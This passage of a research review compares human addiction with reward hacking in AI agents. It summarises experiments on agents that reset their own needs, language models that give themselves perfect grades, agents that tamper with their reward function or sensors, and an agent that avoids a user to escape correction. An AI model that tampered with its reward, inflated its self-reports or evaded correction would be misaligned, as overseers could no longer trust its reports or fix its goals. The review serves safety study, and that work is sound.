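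The ADH1B variant arose between 7,000 and 10,000 years ago, by the estimate of Yi Peng and colleagues (2010), around the time people in China started growing rice, which they could ferment. A simple calculation gives a similar timescale. Suppose carriers of a gene leave 2% more descendants, so that the ratio of carriers to non-carriers grows by 2% each generation. To go from one person in 1,000 to half the population takes

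ln(999) / ln(1.02) ≈ 349 generations

or nearly 9,000 years at 25 years each. The 2% is only an assumption, and researchers aren't sure that drinking was the reason these variants spread. They may have protected people against infections instead.

Even if drinking was the reason, the variants didn't fix the original flaw, because alcohol still acts on the reward system. They add a punishment for drinking, much as a developer might add a penalty for one exploit after finding it. The punishment stops drinking only if it is large enough, and it doesn't protect against other drugs such as cocaine.

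### Faster revisions, fewer trials

A developer could make the equivalent change in an afternoon. Kraus (2025) notes in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* that evolution had no engineer who could pause the process, try out clever test cases and change things. Animal breeding is a closer comparison in this respect. Dmitri Belyaev and his colleagues began an experiment in Siberia in 1959 in which they bred only the tamest foxes, and within ten generations some foxes were eagerly seeking human company.

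Breeders can also get exactly the trait they select for and regret it. Judges at dog shows preferred bulldogs with flat faces, and many bulldogs now struggle to breathe. Owners could see and hear the problem for decades, which suggests that people who can correct a reward function may not do so if they are satisfied with the score.

Evolution had the advantage of testing the drinking variants on millions of people over hundreds of generations, and a harmful variant killed its carriers without ending the species. Developers can run plenty of trials on weak machines, but perhaps very few on a machine powerful enough to stop people from correcting it. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that a method that worked on an AI people can test safely may fail on one that could kill them, because the two are in different situations. Kraus replies that they assume a clean break between the two. If capability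 grows gradually, each generation of machines would be a reasonable guide to the next.

A gradual increase would help most with flaws that appear a little at a time. Sweeteners were like that, since people had sugar for centuries before sucralose, but the pill was more abrupt.

### Loopholes in an engineered reward function

An engineered learner's reward function would very probably contain mismatches, for the same reason that ours does. Its builders would want something they couldn't measure quickly, such as good advice or a healthy company, so they would have to reward something they could. The mismatches might be invisible in training and appear when the machine gained new tools, money or influence. A machine that designs products could also create an equivalent of sucralose for its own reward function.

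Developers' best protection would be knowing their own reward function. For each thing it rewards, they could look for the easiest way to produce it without the intended benefit. This should catch many loopholes, but probably not the ones that depend on inventions nobody has thought of yet. Developers should be able to fix most of the rest within days, provided they notice them and the machine doesn't resist.

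Human history is poor evidence that a mismatch would lead to disaster. People have lived for thousands of years with goals that differ from what evolution selected for, and most of us are glad of some of the results, such as adoption and family planning. But we judge those results by our own goals, whereas the builders of a machine would have to live with the results of the machine's goals.

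## Artificial agents that can trigger their own reward

A programmer can give an artificial agent a button that raises its reward, then train it dozens of times with and without the button. Nobody can rewrite a person's reward function this way. These experiments can test some of the predictions drawn from animals, especially that a learner with access to its reward signal will neglect its work. However, most of the agents tested so far are model-free programs or language models, which are simpler than brain-like AI in an important way.

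### An agent that can reset its own hunger

In *Satisfied, Not Solving*, Metoyer (2026) trained agents with a reward loosely modeled on hunger. The agents played DoorKey, a small grid game in which they had to pick up a key, unlock a door and reach a goal within 640 steps. Reaching the goal at step t earned 1 − 0.9t/640, so a fast solution earned nearly 1. Agents that failed to reach the goal earned nothing.

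Each agent also had three needs: to see new views, to pick things up, and to open or close doors. Every need started at 0.5, grew a little with each step up to a maximum of 1, and fell when the agent did the relevant thing. The agent's total drive was the sum of the squared needs, and its extra reward for each step was the amount by which the drive fell:

D = h₁² + h₂² + h₃²

r = D(before) − D(after)

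This is much like the model of salt-deprived rats, in which the value of a mouthful of salt equals the shortage it relieves. At the start of a game, D is 3 × 0.5² = 0.75.

Metoyer then let some agents reset all three needs to zero with an action that otherwise did nothing. Pressing this reset at the start of the game earns 0.75 at once, but pressing it again earns no lasting profit. Suppose the needs grow by 1/160 per step. Sixteen steps after a reset, each need is back to 0.1 and the drive is 0.03. A second press earns 0.03, but the agent has already lost 0.03 while the drive was rising. Over a game of T steps, everything between the first drive and the last cancels out:

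(D₀ − D₁) + (D₁ − D₂) + … + (D₍T−1₎ − D₍T₎) = D₀ − D₍T₎ ≤ 0.75

An agent that never reaches the goal can earn at most 0.75 in total, however often it presses, because the drive can't fall below zero. Metoyer proves that the same limit holds when later rewards count for less.

Many designers would consider a capped reward like this safe. Metoyer tested it with PPO, a popular model-free method that makes an action more likely when it turns out better than expected. Some runs also normalized the learning signal, rescaling it within each batch of experience.

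| Game | Growth of needs per step | Normalization | Runs solved with reset | Runs solved without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DoorKey | 1/160 | On | 1 of 20 | 20 of 20 |
| DoorKey | 1/160 | Off | 0 of 20 | 20 of 20 |
| DoorKey | 1/40 | On | 1 of 20 | 11 of 20 |
| DoorKey | 1/40 | Off | 0 of 20 | 20 of 20 |
| KeyCorridor, a similar game | 1/160 | On | 0 of 20 | 20 of 20 |

In DoorKey, agents that could reset their needs solved the game in 2 of 80 runs, compared with 71 of 80 without the reset.

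### A failure to learn

These agents neglected their work, as the rats with electrodes did, but neglect was not the best policy, even with the reset. Metoyer worked out the shortest solution for 200 DoorKey layouts. The median solution takes 17 steps and earns 1 − 0.9 × 17/640 ≈ 0.98 from the game alone, which is above the cap of 0.75. With a reset available, an agent could earn at least 1.46 on every layout by pressing once or twice and still reaching the goal, but the trained agents earned about 0.7.

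The agents also didn't press the reset compulsively. Their choices stayed close to random, and in the four DoorKey settings they typically pressed it on 6% to 27% of steps, compared with 14% for a random agent. They usually picked up the key but seldom opened the door. All but one of the 80 agents reached the goal at least once, typically early in training. But of the 77 that reached it and later failed, only seven had even partly learned to reach it again.

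Metoyer suggests an explanation but has not tested it. An agent acting almost at random presses so often that its needs stay low, so it already collects nearly all the reward available from relieving them. This relief also comes constantly, while the goal reward is rare, so most of the learning signal concerns when to press.

A planner should be less prone to this failure because it could work out that finishing the game earns more reward. Metoyer calculated the exact best policy for a smaller grid, and an agent following it pressed once or twice and then went to the goal.

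Some agents without a reset also wasted time by repeatedly picking up and dropping the key when their needs grew quickly, rather like the Brelands' raccoon with its coins. With normalization on, no agent did this when needs grew by 1/160 per step, but 18 of 20 did at 1/30. The behavior relieved one need while the other two stayed near their maximum. In KeyCorridor, the agents tried this early in training, but almost all of them later stopped.

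### Charging for each press

Metoyer next charged the agents for every press, in the DoorKey setting where needs grew by 1/160 and normalization was on.

| Cost per press | Median presses per game | Runs solved |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 39 | 1 of 20 |
| 0.01 | 27 | 3 of 20 |
| 0.1 | 0.4 | 20 of 20 |
| 1 | 0 | 20 of 20 |

With a penalty of 0.01 per press, an agent that pressed 27 times lost 0.27 and could still keep most of the 0.75. With a penalty of 0.1, it would have lost 2.7 for the same presses. Metoyer had predicted that a penalty of 0.1 would not be enough and that only about three of the 20 runs would succeed.

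The penalty deterred the agents more reliably than foot shocks deterred mice, many of which kept pressing for the laser. But the agents could reset only their needs, so they could not cancel the penalty, whereas a program that can overwrite its whole reward could.

The needs helped as long as the agent couldn't reset them. In the same DoorKey setting, agents trained on the game's reward alone solved 11 of 20 runs. Adding the needs raised this to 20, and adding a free reset as well lowered it to 1. Giving a machine helpful intermediate rewards could therefore make it perform worse than leaving them out, if the machine can trigger them itself.

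### A drug in the game of Snake

Behzadan and colleagues tried to reproduce addiction in software. In Snake, the player steers a snake that grows by one square with each seed it eats, and the game ends if it hits a wall or itself. The researchers added a "drug" that gave more reward than a seed but lengthened the snake by several squares, which made the rest of the game harder. The strongest drug gave six times the reward of a seed and added eight squares.

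Agents trained with a drug scored lower than agents in a game where the drug did nothing. They ate slightly more drugs than seeds, but the difference was not statistically significant.

The Snake experiment is weak evidence for Redish's model of addiction, in which a drug causes a prediction error that learning can't cancel. The drug in Snake is an ordinary reward with a delayed drawback, so the agents could learn its value correctly. They may have taken it because they heavily discounted later rewards. Their discount factor was 0.9, so a reward 20 steps away counted for 12% of its full value, and a crowded board later in the game counted for little.

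The experiment also fails to meet its own condition for addiction. Behzadan and colleagues calculate that addiction is certain if

(k − 1)/γ > n² − L

where k is the drug's reward as a multiple of a seed's, n is the width of the grid and L is the snake's starting length. Their grid was 8 squares wide and the snake started at 4, so the right side is 60, and k would have to be more than 55. They describe a k of 6 as satisfying the condition, but it makes the left side only about 5.6.

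### Language models that grade themselves

In *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, Africa and Ting (2026) had two small language models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, classify film reviews, do single-digit arithmetic and summarize news articles. In one condition, the model graded its own answer from 0 to 1 and received that grade as its reward. In a second, it still graded itself, but its reward depended on an outside measure of quality. In a third, it gave no grade and received the outside reward.

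When Llama's own grades set its reward, its reward for summaries rose to about 0.95, while the measured quality of the summaries stayed around 0.05. Quality was about 0.20 when the reward came from outside and Llama didn't grade itself. Africa and Ting prove that a perfect grade is always the best choice for a model whose own grade sets its reward. If honest work earns at most r, which is less than 1, a self-assigned grade of 1 adds at least 1 − r to the immediate reward and doesn't reduce later rewards.

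Reward explained only part of the grade inflation. For summaries, grades exceeded quality by about 0.92 when they counted toward the reward and by about 0.55 when they didn't, so the models were already overconfident. The inflation was much smaller for film reviews, at about 0.20.

Unlike Metoyer's agents, these models were following the best policy for their reward. Their summaries had no effect on that reward, so training did not push them to write good ones. But Mistral still got 75% of its arithmetic right while inflating its grades. A learner can exploit its reward while doing decent work, which would make the exploitation harder to notice.

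### Changing the reward function or its inputs

*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes two ways to corrupt a reward. An agent can change the reward function, as when a game-playing program rewrites its scoring code. Or it can falsify the function's input, as when a self-driving car exploits a GPS fault to appear to have arrived. Metoyer's reset is the second kind, because it changes the needs that the reward function takes as input.

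Everitt and colleagues illustrate the problem with a grid of rocks and diamonds. The designers want the agent to bring diamonds to a goal area and keep rocks out. The reward is

R = a × (diamonds in the area) + b × (rocks in the area)

The designers intend a to be +1 and b to be −1, but the agent starts with a reward function that favors rocks. If the agent visits a user in the grid, the user will correct both values. The agent can also step on two special squares to change the values itself. Its behavior depends on how it evaluates its plans.

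| How the agent evaluates plans | What the best such agent does |
|---|---|
| By the reward it will actually receive | Sets a and b to +1 and collects everything |
| By its current reward function, knowing that a change would alter its later behavior | Avoids the user and collects rocks |
| By its current reward function, planning as if that function would never change | Doesn't avoid the user, and collects diamonds after the correction |
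| By its best guess at what the user intends | Visits the user early and collects diamonds |

The agent that avoids the user is doing what Byrnes calls deliberate incomplete exploration, which in this case keeps a mistake from being corrected. The agent that ignores future changes to its reward function accepts correction, but it would not protect that function from accidental changes either. An agent that tries to learn the user's intentions has a good reason to seek correction. But it might press the user for answers in unwelcome ways, and its designers have to specify correctly how the user's behavior reflects what the user wants.

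An agent that can feed its own sensors false information requires a different remedy. If it is rewarded when its camera shows diamonds, for example, it has an incentive to tape pictures of diamonds over the camera. Everitt and colleagues analyze Bill Hibbard's proposal to base the reward instead on the agent's beliefs about where the diamonds are, since an agent with a good model of the world would still keep track of the real ones. This works only if the reward function can interpret those beliefs, and the way the agent represents them may change as it learns.

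These designs remove the incentive to tamper only if certain assumptions hold, for example that the reward function affects the world solely through the agent's actions. If people could inspect the reward function, the agent might change it to persuade them that it would cooperate. Removing the incentive also doesn't guarantee good behavior from an agent that learns badly. Metoyer's agents abandoned the game even though they had no incentive to.

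### Refusing to learn from a reward

*Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski, 2026) presents agents that evaluate changes to themselves by what they currently value. When an agent gets a reward it didn't predict, the program trains two temporary copies, one that learns from the experience and one that doesn't. It scores the behavior of both with the agent's current estimates of reward and value. If the copy that learned from the experience scores lower, the agent discards the experience. This resembles the idea of a planner that sets its learning rate to zero before it encounters a drug.

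The researchers tried this in four grid games and three simulated robot tasks. In their version of rocks and diamonds, a switch changes the reward for a rock from −1 to +10. Ordinary agents learned to exploit the switch, while the protected agents kept collecting diamonds. Across all seven tasks, the protected agents performed about as well as agents trained on the intended reward.

The method needs some early training without any tampering, although in one game 300 steps were enough. Without this training, the protected agents did no better than ordinary ones. The method would also preserve any bad preference the agent had already learned.

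Opryshko and colleagues also tried freezing the agent's reward model after the early training. This worked as well as the intended reward in five of the seven tasks but failed badly where the frozen model contained mistakes. In one run with a simulated walking robot, the agent's predicted reward rose far above what it could have earned, while its actual performance collapsed. These results give some experimental support to Byrnes's worry about locking in a machine's desires too early, though these agents were much simpler than the machine he has in mind.

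### Goals left over from earlier training

An agent can also pursue the wrong goal without tampering with anything. In *goal misgeneralization*, it learns a goal that earns reward in training but is wrong elsewhere. The best-known example is the CoinRun program that ran past the coin to the end of the level, from *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), by Langosco and colleagues. They also found that the mistake became less common as they placed the coin randomly in more of the training levels. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the experiment and found that agents trained with the coin anywhere in just the last fifth of the level could then find it anywhere.

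In maze experiments, *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) found that agents that missed the intended goal were mostly still able to pursue a different one, rather than merely confused.

These programs had stopped learning from reward when the researchers tested them. An agent that goes on to learn something new is a better comparison with goal drift in animals. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents to find an object of a particular color and shape in a maze. They then retrained copies of these agents to find another object, which gave them 108 agents with different training histories. They put each agent in mazes with two objects, using 276 different pairs, and recorded which object it reached first.

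The retrained agents still favored features of the object they had first learned to find, even when the later training had not rewarded those features. This is a problem for the idea that continued learning is enough to correct an agent's old goals. But the old object did not appear in the second round of training, so the agents could not learn that it was now worthless. Similarly, a former gambler who has stayed out of casinos may still want to play, and a machine whose work changed completely might keep an old goal until it next had an opportunity to pursue it.

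The agents also showed something like the blocking seen in rats. If the second object shared a feature with the first, such as its shape, agents came to value that feature more and learned much less about the new color. The order of training could therefore change an agent's final preferences considerably. These preferences were fairly consistent, since a simple ranking of the objects predicted the more popular object in about 90% of the pairs Brown and Young had held back for testing.

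### Planners with learned world models

No published experiment appears to have let Dreamer, MuZero or one of their successors tamper with its own reward. The closest is a small demonstration in *AIXIJS* (Aslanides, 2016), a collection of agents based on AIXI, a mathematical ideal of a general reinforcement learner. One agent explored a grid in search of a tile that dispensed reward, planning six steps ahead with a model that it updated as it gathered evidence. Another tile in the grid would alter the agent so that everything it perceived brought the maximum reward.

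The agent searched normally until it was within six steps of the tile that altered its reward, then went straight there. Afterward it did nothing useful, because every action brought the same reward. It had never tried the tile, so its model must already have included the tile's effect, whereas a person who has only heard about heroin usually doesn't seek it out.

Dreamer and MuZero have to learn their models, and planning can magnify the models' mistakes. Tian, Wen and Li (2026), in *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?*, studied planners that score an imagined future by how close it comes to a picture of the goal. One standard planner samples 300 sequences of actions, keeps the 30 with the best predicted results, and samples again around those. In a task that involved getting through a door in a wall, 56% of its plans worked after 11 rounds, but only 39% after 30 rounds and 28% after 60, even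 though the model predicted that the plans were getting better.

The cause is selection. A plan can score well because it is good or because the model overrates it, and a longer search finds more of both. Suppose a machine's ordinary work is worth 10, and it also considers strange plans that are worth 0. Its estimates of their worth have random errors with a standard deviation of 3, so each strange plan has about a 0.04% chance of looking better than work. The chance that at least one does is about 2% if the machine considers 50 strange plans, 29% if it considers 800, and 99% if it considers 10,000.

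Tian and colleagues tried 13 combinations of model, task and planner. Seven lost between 14% and 68% of the problems they had solved earlier in the search, and the other six lost at most 8%. Checking whether the planned actions matched the predicted results raised success at the door task from 39% to 76%. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) proves that when an agent has a wide enough range of policies, almost any imperfect model will rank some pair of them in the wrong order. The proof doesn't show that a planner will choose the worse policy, and the paper also derives a limit on how far ahead an agent can plan while keeping such errors small.

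### Would the planner expect the reward?

What a planner like Dreamer would do with its reward channel depends mainly on its reward predictor. *Dynamics-Aligned Latent Imagination in Contextual World Models for Zero-Shot Generalization* (2025) explains that Dreamer imagines futures without new observations and predicts reward from its own internal state. Real reward can affect its plans only after the predictor has learned from it.

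If the predictor doesn't generalize to tampered states, the planner has no reason to seek them. The predictor might rate a machine sitting idle beside an altered reward memory the same as any other idle machine. The planner would then keep working, like the planner that had never tried a drug. A single accident could end this protection, since training moves the predicted reward toward the reward received. Overrated plans make such an accident more likely. Most strange plans would bring less reward than predicted, and the machine would learn to rate them lower, but a plan that happened to trigger the reward channel would bring the high reward predicted.

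If the predictor does extend to tampered states, the planner should tamper as soon as it finds a way to do so and the predicted reward outweighs the drawbacks, as the agent on the grid did. A warning from a designer would help only if it changed the prediction. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) suggested penalizing the agent when it plans to replace its reward function, before it acts on the plan. The designers would need to recognize such a plan inside the agent's model.

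The predictor probably extends to some types of tampering more readily than others. It learns to associate reward with what the agent perceives, so it should predict reward from falsified perceptions even the first time. Opryshko and colleagues included a game like this, in which an agent waters tomatoes but can use a bucket that makes every square look like a watered tomato. Their safeguard worked there only when they gave it a model that tracked the real state of the garden. Overwriting a number in memory might not change anything the agent normally perceives, so a predictor trained on ordinary experience would be less likely to anticipate the reward, although a machine that could read its own code might still anticipate it.

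Dreamer trains its reward predictor to match whatever reward arrives, including false reward. So although it predicts reward from its internal state, it only superficially resembles Hibbard's proposal to reward beliefs instead of observations. Programmers could screen what the predictor learns from, or freeze it and risk preserving its mistakes. Opryshko and colleagues' screening method worked with a learned model of the environment in one simple game. Nobody has shown that it works with a model as complicated as the one in *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, which supports sequences of more than 20,000 mouse and keyboard actions.

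A direct test would take fairly few resources. Researchers could train a Dreamer agent on a simple game, then open a door to a tile that sets its reward to the maximum. If the agent went straight to the tile, that would show that its reward predictions extend to tampering. If it ignored the tile until it stepped on it by accident and then kept returning, it would be behaving much more like a person who becomes addicted to a drug after trying it.
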